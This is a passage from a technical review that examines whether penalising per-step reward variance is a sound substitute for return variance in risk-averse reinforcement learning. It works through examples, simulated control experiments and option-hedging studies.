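where w is the weight of the step, and mₜ and E[R] are the policy's mean reward at that step and overall before the change. Between policies with the same E[R], only the part 2cwmₜ differs. A positive c therefore increases the penalty most for policies that expect a high reward at that step, and a negative c does the opposite.

Suppose that policies A and B above both have to pay an entry fee of 4 at the first step, which has weight 0.1. Before the fee, the mean first reward is 1.9 under A and 1 under B. The fee raises Var(R) from 0.9 to 1.62 under A and from 0.25 to 1.69 under B. This reverses the surrogate's ranking, putting A above B, even though both policies pay the same unavoidable fee. Adding the same constant to *every* reward would not change the ranking, because the common mean would shift by the same amount.

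Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue against the per-step measure in *An Alternative to Variance* by shifting a single reward. They calculate that in their maze, raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 increases Var(R) on the safe route from 10 to about 36.4, while the return variance stays at 0. The argument is clearest when all the policies being compared collect the shifted reward. If some never reach the goal, raising its reward increases the expected return of only those that do, so the mean-variance ranking should shift in their favour. The surrogate ranking may shift the other way, since the surrogate can assign a lower value to a larger reward than to a smaller one.

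Potential-based reward shaping is a more systematic change of this kind. It guides a learner by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is a function that the designer chooses. In the discounted sum, the Φ(s′) of each step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next:

Σₜ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and all runs begin in the same state, shaping changes every return by the same constant, so it affects neither the return variance nor the mean-variance ranking. If the initial state is random, Φ(s₀) differs between runs and the return variance can change too.

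For policy A, let the shaping potential Φ be −1 in the state with reward 0, and 0 in all other states. The reward of 1.9 becomes 1.9 − 0.9 = 1 and the reward of 0 becomes 0 + 1 = 1, so A's per-step variance falls from 0.9 to 0. B's rewards stay the same, and the surrogate correctly ranks A above B. If Φ is instead +1 in that state, A's rewards become 2.8 and −1, and its per-step variance rises to 3.6. Both potentials leave the return variance at 0. A designer who adds shaping to speed up learning may therefore change the degree of risk aversion without noticing.

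In principle, shaping can also make the surrogate more accurate. Let Φ(s) be the policy's own mean return v(s). From a fixed starting state, the shaped rewards δₜ then measure only surprises: their mean is 0 in every state, and they are uncorrelated over time. The cross terms in the return variance disappear, which gives

Var(G) = Σₜ γ²ᵗ E[δₜ²] ≤ Σₜ γᵗ E[δₜ²] = Var(δ)/(1 − γ)

where Var(δ) is the per-step variance of the shaped reward. This bound divides by 1 − γ only once, while Lemma 1 divides by its square. Under A, every δₜ is 0. Under B, the first reward reveals whether the return will be 5 or 15 instead of the expected 10, a surprise of 5 in either direction, and nothing later is surprising. So Var(δ) is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, and the bound equals the true return variance of 25. But each policy needs its own Φ, so the reward depends on the policy again, which is the difficulty that the Fenchel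 reformulation was meant to remove.

### The dispute over what counts as risk

Zhang and colleagues describe per-step reward variance, Var(R), as a "proxy (upper bound)" for the variance of the return. Luo and colleagues argue that it is "not an appropriate surrogate", mainly because when the policy, transitions and rewards are all deterministic, the return variance is 0, but Var(R) is positive unless all the rewards are equal.

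Bisi and colleagues acknowledge that Var(R) loses the correlations between rewards at different times, but they value its sensitivity to short-term swings. Cacciamani and colleagues agree that the total reward is not enough, because the timing of profits and losses matters to financial institutions for financing and budgeting. They disagree about swings known in advance, which they think carry no financial risk. They accept that preferring even rewards has worked well in hedging, but they consider this in a sense an accident, because good hedging policies tend to produce even rewards anyway.

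A third policy, C, helps to distinguish these positions. It starts with the same coin flip as B, but then alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of repeating the first reward. Its mean reward is also 1. In the table, I is the per-step variance measured against a separate mean for each time step.

| Policy | Var(G) | I | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain, alternating 1.9 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
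| B: 0.5 or 1.5, repeated forever | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: 0.5 or 1.5, then alternating | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For an investor who only cares about the total, A is best, C is almost as good and B is much worse. Luo and colleagues are right about this goal, and neither per-step measure serves it reliably. A department that sets a budget at the start and has to explain each departure from it has reason to use I. It should choose A, whose payments always match the plan, and may well be indifferent between B and C. Someone who has to live on each payment and can't save or borrow has reason to avoid A, where every second payment is 0. Uneven payments are a problem for this person even if they arrive on schedule, so Var(R) is the most suitable of the three measures.

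Much therefore depends on whether the agent can carry reward from one period to another. With a savings account, A's recipient could turn the payments into a steady income. The stuttering video stream of Brázdil and colleagues is also perfectly predictable, and a buffer in the player would smooth playback by storing data for later.

Bisi and colleagues' trading desk example only partly supports their case. Nobody can predict the price swings that such a desk has to answer for, so the measure I includes them too. The example is therefore a good reason to count short-term surprises. Justifying a penalty on planned differences, like those in the deterministic process with actions a and b, also requires showing that evenly spread rewards are valuable in themselves.

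Luo and colleagues propose penalising the Gini deviation of the return, which is half the expected absolute difference between the returns of two independent runs. It is 0 for A and 2.5 for B, so it ranks them as return variance does. It grows in proportion to the rewards, while variance grows with their square. Their learner needs several complete runs for each update, so it uses data less efficiently than methods that update after every step. The standard deviation is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but Luo and colleagues wrongly state this inequality for the variance. A return of 0 or 0.1 with equal probability has a variance of 0.0025 and a Gini deviation of 0.025.

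### Cases in which the ranking is safe

If all the policies being compared have the same E[W], then Var(R) and (1 − γ)² Var(G) differ only by a constant, so the surrogate ranks policies with equal means correctly for every λ. With λ = β/(1 − γ), it also ranks policies with different means correctly, because the same constant separates the two objectives for every policy. In the simplest case, the reward never changes within a run. For example, an agent might choose between contracts that each pay a fixed amount per period, with the amount uncertain until it signs. E[W] is then 0 for every contract. One-step tasks are also safe, because the return is a single reward.

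For policies with equal means, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the policy with the lower return variance does not have the higher E[W]. This holds if the policies differ in the size of their fluctuations but not in the pattern over time. Suppose two policies have a mean reward of 1 at every step, and one policy's deviations from 1 are twice the other's in every run. Its return variance and per-step variance are then both four times as large, whatever the correlations between steps.

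Noise that depends on the agent's location can also be safe. If one region adds independent noise to the reward, each visit increases both variances. Among policies whose rewards are otherwise the same, one that is less likely at every time step to be in the region has a lower Var(R) and a lower Var(G). Luo and colleagues concede that MVPI achieves low return randomness in tasks of this type. The condition must hold at every time step because a policy that visits the region briefly at the start can still have the higher return variance, as "early" and "late" show.

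Lemma 1 gives a test that needs no assumptions about the pattern of rewards. If a new policy's Var(R) is below (1 − γ)² times the old policy's Var(G), the new policy must have the lower return variance. If the old policy's rewards are independent and γ = 0.99, Var(R) has to fall to less than 1/199 of its old value before the test can confirm an improvement. A designer who can run both policies many times will learn much more by comparing the variances of their observed returns.

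## Evidence from simulated control tasks

The constructed examples prove that lowering per-step reward variance can raise return variance, but only experiments can show how often this happens when an agent learns a task. The two main sets of experiments, from 2021 and 2023, support opposite conclusions. A method may fail in these experiments because its objective ranks the wrong policy first, or because the learner doesn't find the top-ranked policy. The second kind of failure is little evidence for or against per-step reward variance as a surrogate.

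### Eight robot tasks

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which researchers test learning algorithms on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged robot run. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested algorithms on eight of these tasks. The simulated physics is deterministic, so they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action. They trained each algorithm for a million steps and repeated the training 10 times. Afterwards they measured the return in 100 further episodes and scored the algorithm by the mean return minus λ times the variance of the returns, with λ = 1.

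The table shows the results for TRVO and for MVPI with TD3 as its learner. Each entry is the percentage change from plain TD3, which ignores risk.

| Task | MVPI mean | MVPI variance | MVPI score | TRVO mean | TRVO variance | TRVO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +3 × 10⁷ | −321 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | +1 | −41 | +42 | −17 | +365 | −367 |
| HalfCheetah | −44 | −98 | +99 | −87 | −92 | +92 |
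| Walker2d | −55 | −88 | +88 | −61 | 0 | −1 |
| Swimmer | −2 | −53 | +4 | −7 | +18 | −10 |
| Hopper | −3 | −71 | +72 | −25 | −57 | +57 |
| Reacher | −1 | 0 | −1 | −12 | +102 | −48 |
| Ant | −53 | −96 | +96 | −85 | −97 | +97 |

MVPI scored higher than plain TD3 in six of the eight tasks and higher than TRVO in seven. Its return variance was 41 to 98 percent lower than TD3's in six tasks, although it penalised the variance of single rewards. The best support for the surrogate in this comparison comes from Hopper, Swimmer and InvertedDoublePendulum, where this reduction lowered the mean return by at most 3 percent.

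In HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, MVPI lowered the mean return by 44 to 55 percent. Part of the drop in variance on these tasks is due simply to smaller returns. If all of a robot's returns shrink by 55 percent, their variance falls by 80 percent, but the robot is no more consistent relative to its mean return. Variance in Walker2d fell by 88 percent, so shrinkage could account for most of the drop. In HalfCheetah, shrinkage alone would lower the variance by 69 percent, but it fell by 98 percent.

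The Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean return by its standard deviation, corrects for this effect. MVPI raises the ratio by 285 percent in HalfCheetah, 130 percent in Ant and 30 percent in Walker2d. By this measure, MVPI again beats TD3 in six tasks and TRVO in seven. TRVO has the better ratio only in Reacher, where the ratio is misleading because the returns are negative. TRVO has a lower mean than TD3 in Reacher and twice the variance, but dividing a negative mean by a larger standard deviation moves the ratio closer to zero, which counts as a 21 percent improvement.

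### A score that consists mostly of variance

In HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, the score improves by almost exactly the percentage by which the variance falls, regardless of how the mean changes. This pattern implies that plain TD3's return variance is many times its mean return, so its score is negative. A policy with a return of zero in every episode would score zero, an improvement of 100 percent, and would therefore beat both MVPI and TRVO in all four tasks.

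Variance is in squared units, so it grows quickly with the size of the returns, and a coefficient of 1 can make the penalty too large. A robot with a mean return of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 100 is quite consistent, but with that coefficient its score is 3,000 − 10,000 = −7,000. An agent maximising this score would prefer a constant return of zero, which few designers would want.

Zhang and colleagues trained three methods that penalise return variance directly: the method of Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor; that of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh; and MVP, the 2018 method of Xie, Liu and colleagues, which applies Fenchel duality to return variance. Mean return stayed flat throughout training in every task, except that MVP did reasonably well in Reacher. They suspect that noisy gradients are the cause, because two of the methods use the squared return and the third randomly perturbs a neural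 network's parameters. They conclude that per-step reward variance is more efficient to optimise and scales better than return variance.

The noise is real, but it may not be the only cause of the flat learning curves. The three methods penalised return variance with coefficients of 0.5, 1 or 2. With penalties this large, a robot that barely moves may be close to optimal, and the learning curve would then be flat even if the learner worked perfectly. Repeating the test with coefficients a thousand times smaller would help to separate the two explanations.

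### Different learners and different objectives

TRVO's return variance was higher than TD3's in four tasks. In InvertedPendulum it was 30 million percent higher, mainly because TD3's variance was almost zero. Based on the scores, TRVO's variance in that task was about 3.2 times its mean return. If the mean were 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 57.

These increases don't show that penalising per-step reward variance backfired, because the TRVO columns differ from plain TD3 in both the penalty and the learner. Zhang and colleagues implemented TRVO as MVPI with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used relative of TRPO, in place of TD3. They didn't test plain PPO, which would have shown the effect of the penalty alone. They attribute MVPI's lead over TRVO to TD3's lead over PPO. The comparison of MVPI with plain TD3 is better evidence of the penalty's effect, since both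 use the same learner.

MVPI trains on the variance of single rewards but is scored on the variance of the return, with a weight of 1 on the variance in both. As in the discounted case, the right conversion between the per-step weight λ and the return weight β depends on how rewards are correlated over time. In an undiscounted episode of T steps, λ should equal β if the rewards are independent and identically distributed, and T times β if they are constant within each run. A robot that stumbles probably earns less for many steps afterwards, so its rewards are likely to lie between these cases. The score then penalises variability more heavily than the training objective does. A low score could reflect this mismatch even if MVPI optimised its own objective well.

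In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also compare MVPI and TRVO on the mean minus λ times the variance of single rewards, and MVPI again generally does better. This test matches the training objective more closely, so it measures how well each algorithm optimises the surrogate, but not how well the surrogate controls return variance.

The appendix repeats the main comparison with λ = 0.5 and λ = 2. In Walker2d, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 to 2 increases the loss of mean return from 37 to 55 to 65 percent and the reduction in variance from 80 to 88 to 91 percent. Ant shows the same pattern, as expected from a working risk penalty. But in Swimmer, the reduction in variance shrinks from 69 to 53 to 13 percent as the penalty grows. At λ = 2, MVPI beats TD3 in only five tasks, although Zhang and colleagues describe the relative performance as the same. Their tables have no error bars, so some of the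 smaller differences may be due to chance.

A much simpler test concerns learning from stored data. In a process with four states, the agent chooses between an action whose outcome is certain and one that leads to either of two states with equal probability. With larger values of λ, the offline version of MVPI chooses the uncertain action less often, as it should.

### A maze with a reward that is too large

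Luo and colleagues argued in 2023 that risk-averse methods need tasks in which the risk-averse policy is obvious. Their maze is a six-by-six grid with two routes to a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, except that the shorter route passes through a red square where the reward is −15, −1 or 13, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The mean reward there is also −1, but the variance is 0.8 × 14² = 156.8. The longer route avoids the square, so its return is certain and only slightly lower than the shorter route's mean return.

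The safe route consists of ten moves with reward −1 and a final move with the goal reward g. If one averages over these 11 steps without discounting, the per-step reward variance is

(1/11)(10/11)(g + 1)²

This reproduces the earlier values of 10 and 36.4 for goal rewards of 10 and 20, and gives 139 for a goal reward of 40. The return variance remains 0.

Luo and colleagues ran MVPI with λ = 0.2 and Q-learning, a standard method for small problems. MVPI found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but not when the reward was 40. They report these outcomes only in words, without learning curves, and explain them by working through the first round.

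An untrained agent wanders until the episode ends after 100 moves. With γ = 0.999, its return is about −95, so the dual variable y starts at about −0.095. The goal reward of 20 then becomes

20 − 0.2 × 400 + 0.4 × 20 × (−0.095) ≈ −61

and the red square has an average modified reward of −32.5. Reaching the goal is now unpleasant, but wandering for 100 moves is worse. Luo and colleagues put the modified return at about −70 for the safe route and −95 for wandering. They leave the ordinary rewards of −1 unmodified in this calculation. Modifying them too gives about −72 and −111, which doesn't change the ranking. A goal reward of 40, however, becomes −281.5, so the agent does best to stay away from the goal.

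This explains what happens from a poor start, but MVPI can get stuck at local optima, so a better optimiser might have succeeded. The values of the mean-volatility objective show whether it would have. The table gives them for λ = 0.2, with rewards of 0 after the episode ends, multiplied by 1,000 to put them on the scale of returns.

| Policy | Return | Var(G) | Mean-volatility objective × 1,000 |
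|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route, goal reward 20 | 9.8 | 0 | −71 |
| Safe route, goal reward 40 | 29.6 | 0 | −289 |
| Never reaching the goal | −95.2 | 0 | −112 |

With a goal reward of 40, the surrogate ranks wandering above the safe route. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore wander, and MVPI would leave the safe route if it started there, so the fault is in the surrogate objective. The mean-variance objective ranks the safe route higher for any β, because both returns are certain and the safe route's is about 125 higher.

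But the error depends on λ. The surrogate ranks the safe route above wandering if λ is below about 0.33 with a goal reward of 20, or below about 0.083 with a goal reward of 40. Luo and colleagues searched over 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so only 0.2 could work with the smaller reward, and none could with the larger. A λ of 0.05 would have ranked the safe route first even with the larger reward. At that value, the red square adds a penalty of 0.05 × 156.8 = 7.8, which outweighs the benefit of the shorter route unless that route is at least eight moves shorter.

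The experiment shows that a designer has to retune λ after a change that doesn't alter the risk of either route, but it doesn't show that per-step reward variance is useless in the maze. The designer can work out the right range by hand in a maze with 11 moves. On a task whose best policy is unknown, however, an agent that avoids the goal may look like one that has failed to learn.

Methods that penalise return variance also did worse with the larger goal reward, but for a different reason. One such method estimates the mean return from half of its episodes and the gradient from the other half, which avoids the double-sampling bias. It performed well with a goal reward of 20 but no longer reached the goal when the reward was 40. Its objective still ranks the safe route first, so the method failed to learn the policy that its objective favours. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared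 return in the gradient, which grows rapidly with the goal reward.

Their own method penalises the Gini deviation of the return. It estimates the gradient by sorting the returns of a batch of episodes and using the gaps between neighbouring returns, so it never squares a return. It learned the safe route with each of the two goal rewards.

### Landing and noisy regions

In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft receives a reward of 100 for coming to rest on the ground. Luo and colleagues added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 90 to the reward for landing on the right half of the ground, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left. MVPI, this time with the deep Q-learning algorithm DQN and again with λ = 0.2, did not learn to land at all.

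The cause is again the size of one reward. With λ = 0.2, the smallest value in the search, and y close to 0, the modified reward for landing is 100 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,900. It is positive only if λ is below about 0.01. With λ = 0.005, landing on the left would have been worth 100 − 50 = 50. Landing on the right would have been worth 100 − 0.005 × (10,000 + 8,100) = 9.5, if the noise arrives in the same step as the landing reward. As in the maze, MVPI's objective ranked the wrong behaviour first, and a much smaller λ might have corrected the ranking.

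The methods that penalise return variance also failed in LunarLander. One of them learned to land partway through training and then lost the ability, which suggests unstable learning. Their coefficients may also have been too large. At β = 0.4, one of the values Luo and colleagues used, a standard deviation of 30 in the return gives a penalty of 360, more than three times the reward for landing. The Gini method achieved about the same return as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often.

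MVPI did much better in three MuJoCo tasks where the risk depends on location. In InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, Luo and colleagues marked off a region where every reward contains extra noise with a standard deviation of 10. With TD3 as its learner, MVPI learned to avoid the region in all three. At λ = 0.2, the noise adds a penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20 for each step in the region. Because the noise is independent from step to step, it also raises return variance, so avoidance correctly ranks first under the surrogate.

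These successes are easier than they may appear because the robot in HalfCheetah and Swimmer receives the same reward for moving left as for moving right, so it can avoid the noise without giving up speed. The tasks therefore test whether the agent detects risk but provide little evidence of how it trades risk against reward. Luo and colleagues also left out other MuJoCo tasks because even risk-neutral learning failed there once they added similar noise.

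*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that in environments where agents can move both forward and backward, policies may earn high returns while wandering near the starting point, which makes it unclear what counts as risk-averse behaviour. The paper describes designing good test environments as a research problem in its own right.

In two further versions of HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the agent receives reward only for moving forward, and the noise shrinks as it does so, with a standard deviation of 10 × (1 − X/20) at positive position X. Luo and colleagues reason that the agent should move as far forward as it can, since this raises the return and reduces the noise. Only agents trained with their Gini method clearly tended to do so. Luo and colleagues count the result as a failure of MVPI and consider their method less sensitive to the choice of rewards.

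The cause of this failure is harder to identify. The noise begins only when X is positive and is strongest just after the start. A robot that stays slightly behind the starting line avoids the noise, while one that runs forward has to cross the noisiest stretch first. With a large enough penalty, staying put is therefore the best policy under the mean-variance objective as well. The noise is also independent between steps, so each noisy step increases both the per-step reward variance and the return variance. MVPI may have had too large a λ, or it may have settled at a local optimum near the start, where a fast gait is penalised because its rewards are far above the current mean. The published distances the robots moved fit both explanations.

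### Newer methods that work with the return

The argument for the surrogate rests mostly on return variance being hard to optimise, so it is weaker if other measures of how widely returns spread are easier to optimise. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine such measures, all applied to the return, using two standard policy-gradient methods. In these tests, penalties based on variance made learning unstable, while the Gini deviation and the CVaR deviation (the mean return minus the mean of the worst returns) performed consistently across sources of randomness and tasks. The paper also qualifies the 2023 results slightly, because it describes the earlier estimate of the Gini gradient as biased and improves it.

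These results support Zhang and colleagues' claim that learning with return variance is unreliable, but they suggest a remedy other than the per-step surrogate for a designer who cares about the total return. This remedy still needs complete episodes, while MVPI can learn from single transitions.

Learning from single transitions is no longer an advantage of per-step penalties alone. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, build an off-policy method on TD3 for the entropic risk measure

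(1/b) log E[exp(bG)]

where a negative b makes the agent risk-averse. For small b, this is approximately E[G] + (b/2) Var(G), so it is close to a mean-variance objective with β = −b/2. Unlike return variance, it has a recursion that works backwards from the next state, though a nonlinear one.

The difficulty is numerical, because the exponential of a large return overflows and the exponential of a very negative number is practically zero, so the gradients explode or vanish. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, a direct implementation learned the best policy for only one of the four values of b that Granados and Pacheco tried. Their version, which works with logarithms and limits the size of the gradient, succeeded with all four. They also report that it reliably learns risk-sensitive policies in risky versions of MuJoCo tasks. However, its off-policy gradient is an approximation that has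 been proven to improve only policies that store a separate action for each state.

### A grid world in which episodes end at random

The problem in the maze came from penalising planned differences in reward between steps. Cacciamani and colleagues' inhomogeneous reward volatility removes that penalty. On the safe route, the goal reward always arrives at the eleventh step, so it equals the mean for that step and adds no risk, however large it is. This works because the arrival time is fixed, and their 2026 grid world tests the measure when the arrival time varies.

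The agent receives 35 at the goal, −35 at an obstacle and −1 at every other step. Each episode lasts at most 35 steps, and random moves can delay the agent. A nearly risk-neutral agent takes the short route through a narrow gap between obstacles. A moderately risk-averse agent still takes this dangerous route but makes the two unnecessary moves described earlier.

Timing strongly affects this agent's objective because the penalty is large. A run that reaches the goal one step late loses 1 unit of return, but at the step when it should have arrived, its reward is −1 instead of 35, a difference of 36. Inhomogeneous volatility squares that difference, and the later arrival doesn't cancel it, so the agent can improve its objective by waiting in the other runs until the delayed ones catch up.

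With high risk aversion, the agent heads straight for an obstacle. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this reasonable for such an agent. If it avoided the obstacles for all 35 steps, it would usually collect −35, and sometimes less when a random move took it into an obstacle. Hitting an obstacle immediately ends the episode and gives it −35 with less uncertainty.

Two gentler penalties on rewards above the target were also tested. With the first, which becomes linear for large rewards, the agent takes a longer, safer route to the goal at fairly high risk aversion, but the route includes a pointless round trip. With the second, which is derived from exponential utility, a larger reward is always better for a given target. The round trip disappears, though one of the resulting routes still contains unnecessary moves before the goal.

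These detours appear to be optimal under the objective and are unlikely to result from failed learning. Cacciamani and colleagues solved the decision problem exactly for each set of targets, so only the outer search over targets could have missed a better solution.

Cacciamani and colleagues suggest that the detours could be prevented by letting the agent hold back part of a reward and release it at a later step. An agent that reached the goal early could then collect its 35 on schedule without wasting moves. But the agent would also have to choose a continuous amount to hold back at every step, which makes the exact solution infeasible. Their neural-network method, IVO, could still handle the problem, but it doesn't reproduce the detours even without the reserve, so the idea that the reserve would remove them remains a conjecture.

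## Evidence from trading, hedging and order execution

Bisi and colleagues designed the per-step penalty for trading, and researchers have since applied it to several financial tasks, where the reward is usually the profit and loss (P&L) of a single period. Per-step reward variance matches return variance almost perfectly in hedging, but in the sale of a large block of shares the two differ so much that the penalty rules out the safest plan.

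### Why a desk watches its daily result

Bisi and colleagues cite daily accountability as a reason to penalise per-step variance. *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli, 2020) gives another reason, which applies even to a trader who only cares about the final total. A real portfolio goes through a single price history, and if it loses too much along the way, the trader may close the position early, even if the strategy would have recovered.

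Per-step reward variance captures only part of this danger. Suppose one strategy loses 1 on each of ten days and then gains 1 on each of the next ten, while another alternates between losing 1 and gaining 1 over the same twenty days. Without discounting, both have a total of 0 and a per-step variance of 1. But the cumulative loss reaches 10 under the first strategy and only 1 under the second, so a rule that closes the position at a loss of 5 would stop only the first. The penalty discourages large single-day losses but not losing streaks, because it ignores the order of the rewards.

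### A simulated portfolio and a stock index

The most direct financial test of the surrogate is a simulated portfolio task in the 2019 preprint by Bisi and colleagues. An investor divides money between a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate and illiquid assets that pay a changing rate and may default. Bisi and colleagues compared VOLA-PG, which penalises per-step variance, with a method by Di Castro, Tamar and Mannor that penalises return variance. They trained both with a range of risk-aversion coefficients and plotted mean return against return variance. The two frontiers almost coincided, so penalising per-step variance gave nearly the same trade-off as penalising return variance directly.

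This is a fair test because it compares both methods on the measure that only the second one optimises. But it is one small task, and its result appears only in the preprint. The abstract of the published version by Bisi and colleagues describes two financial environments with real market data, so the simulated portfolio is evidently not one of them.

The preprint also contains a test on historical prices of the S&P 500 index. Each day the agent buys, sells or stays out of the market, and pays a fee when it changes its position. TRVO reached a better frontier than VOLA-PG after the same number of updates. Since both methods optimise the mean-volatility objective, this result supports TRVO as an optimiser but provides little evidence on whether the objective is a good substitute for mean-variance.

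### Hedging an option

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The option's value moves with the asset's price, and the holder can offset this exposure by selling some of the asset. The standard Black–Scholes model gives the amount to sell, called the delta, which is the change in the option's value per unit change in the asset's price. If trading were free and continuous and prices followed the model, this "delta hedge" would remove the risk. But every adjustment costs money, so a hedger has to weigh a more precise hedge against the cost of trading.

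Vittori and colleagues trained TRVO agents to hedge a 60-day call option, with five adjustments a day. They simulated the asset's price as a random walk in percentage terms that starts at 100, with no drift and an annual volatility of 20 percent. The strike is also 100, and the option is worth about 3.24 at the start. If h is the amount of the asset sold, the reward at each step is

r = change in option value − h × (change in asset price) − trading cost

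The agent observes the asset price, the option value, the delta and its current hedge. Vittori and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each value of λ and tested the agents on 2,000 new price paths.

Without trading costs, the agents learn to reproduce the delta hedge. With costs similar to those of liquid index futures, the delta hedge costs 0.286 on average, about 9 percent of the option's initial value. The agents save money by trading later and less. They adjust their hedge only when it is too far from the delta, and the higher λ is, the smaller the gap at which they trade.

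The table compares the agents with the delta hedge. "Gain" is the difference in average total P&L, and "spread" is the difference in its standard deviation. The last four columns show results from two tests that the agents took without extra training, one in a market with 30 percent volatility and one on a portfolio of options with strikes from 90 to 110.

| λ | Gain, original option | Spread, original option | Gain, volatile market | Spread, volatile market | Gain, mixed strikes | Spread, mixed strikes |
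|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.17 | 0.20 | +0.37 | 0.15 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.13 | +0.08 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 | +0.02 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 |

The penalty on individual rewards clearly controls the spread of the total P&L. As λ rises from 0.5 to 5, the standard deviation of the total P&L on the original option falls from well above that of the delta hedge to slightly below it. At λ = 5 the agent also has a higher average P&L than the delta hedge. This gain must come entirely from lower trading costs, because the simulated price has no drift and hedging trades therefore average zero profit before costs. The agent saves about half of the delta hedge's costs at λ = 2 and more than a quarter at λ = 5.

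Vittori and colleagues conclude that the agents are robust. The gains carry over to the volatile market and to mixed strikes, but the agents no longer have a lower spread than the delta hedge. Every agent tested in these two settings had a larger one, so a trader who cared only about risk would have kept the delta hedge. The researchers' first attempts to hedge options with different maturities together also failed, because the agents had trouble learning that an expired option no longer needs a hedge.

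At λ = 2, the agent did better than the delta hedge on 81 percent of the price paths. Vittori and colleagues report an average difference of 0.15 on the paths where it did better and −0.014 on those where it did worse. The second figure can't be right as described, because they also report that the agent did worse by 0.09 or more on one path in twenty, which alone would bring the average for the worse paths below −0.02. The figures are consistent if the total gain and total loss were each divided by all 2,000 paths, since 0.15 − 0.014 is about 0.14, the gain in the table. In that case, the agent's average shortfall on the paths where it did worse is 0.014/0.19, or about 0.07.

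When Vittori and colleagues quadrupled trading costs, the costs became the main source of variation in the delta hedge's P&L. An agent that trades less can then reduce both its costs and the variation in its P&L, so less risk aversion can unexpectedly lead to a safer total P&L.

The delta hedge is a weak baseline in a market with trading costs because it ignores them. Vittori and colleagues expect professional market makers to use more sophisticated tools. Daluiso and colleagues list several earlier studies that use classical control theory to optimise hedging under trading costs, and a strategy from one of them would have been a stronger baseline.

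Vittori and colleagues also didn't train an agent on return variance, so the study can't show whether the surrogate performs worse. That comparison may be hard to run with standard learning algorithms. According to Cacciamani and colleagues, Neagu and colleagues tried several such algorithms in 2025 for hedging with a risk measure on the total return, and only direct policy search gave satisfactory results. Direct gradient descent on the policy is possible when the whole simulation is a differentiable function of the actions, which it often isn't outside hedging.

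### Why the penalty suits a good hedge

A good hedge keeps the P&L close to zero at every step, so its rewards vary little over time or across runs. The penalty on planned differences between steps, which causes many misrankings elsewhere, is therefore close to zero for a good hedge.

In this simulation the agreement with return variance goes further. Neither the asset price nor the option value has any expected change over the next step, whatever has happened so far. Before costs, the expected reward is therefore zero at every step for *every* hedging policy, good or bad, and rewards at different times are uncorrelated. Without discounting, an episode of T steps then has

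Var(G) = Σₜ Var(rₜ) = T × Var(R)

The per-step reward variance and the return variance differ only by the constant factor T, so both rank all policies in the same order. Trading costs make this relation slightly inexact, because they lower the mean reward and may stay high for many steps in a row when the option's delta keeps changing.

The result depends on how the designer records the reward. Vittori and colleagues include the change in the option's model value at every step, which they call the accounting formulation. The designer could instead record only cash flows, which are the price paid for the option at the start, the gains and losses on the hedge, and the payoff at the end. This changes the per-step variance but not the total reward. Each gain or loss on the hedge would count as variation, and nothing would offset it until the option expired. Ignoring costs, the policy with the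 lowest per-step variance would leave the option unhedged until the last step, exposing the holder to nearly all of the risk that hedging should remove.

Adding the change in model value is a form of potential-based reward shaping, with the option's value as the potential. Each reward then measures how far the outcome differed from what the model predicted, which is when per-step variance tracks return variance well. Vittori and colleagues chose the accounting formulation for other reasons. It helps the agent learn faster and handle new options, and trading systems already calculate the values it needs.

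Hedging also removes most of the difficulty that led to the Fenchel reformulation. The delta hedge loses 0.286 over about 300 steps, so its mean per-step reward is roughly −0.001. Because this mean is so close to zero, r − λ(r − E[R])² is almost the same as r − λr², a fixed reward that any standard algorithm can maximise. Kolm and Ritter used this simpler reward for hedging in 2019. Vittori and colleagues object that it only approximates the variance and could lead to suboptimal policies. But an optimal policy for the mean-volatility objective also maximises r − κr² with κ = λ/(1 + 2λE[R]), and at λ = 2 this κ exceeds λ by less than half a percent. Any large advantage of TRVO over the earlier method in this task would therefore have to come from the learning algorithm, not the objective.

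Cacciamani and colleagues, including Vittori and his co-author Trapletti, consider this fit between penalty and task in a sense accidental. Success in hedging therefore doesn't imply success in tasks where a good policy has uneven rewards.

### Hedging against a default

Daluiso and colleagues apply the method to credit valuation adjustment (CVA), the value a bank puts on the losses it would suffer if a trading partner defaulted. Changes in CVA affect the bank's daily profit and loss. A trader can offset some of these changes with credit default swaps, which pay out if the partner defaults, and with instruments tied to the underlying deals. The usual baseline is again a delta hedge, which cancels the effect of small market movements.

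A default causes the full loss at once, so a hedge against small changes in the probability of default may be the wrong size for the default itself. Per-step variance accounts for this jump because it squares the loss on the day it happens. Defaults are rare, and an agent needs enough examples in training to learn from them, so Daluiso and colleagues use importance sampling, which simulates defaults more often than they would occur and corrects for this with weights.

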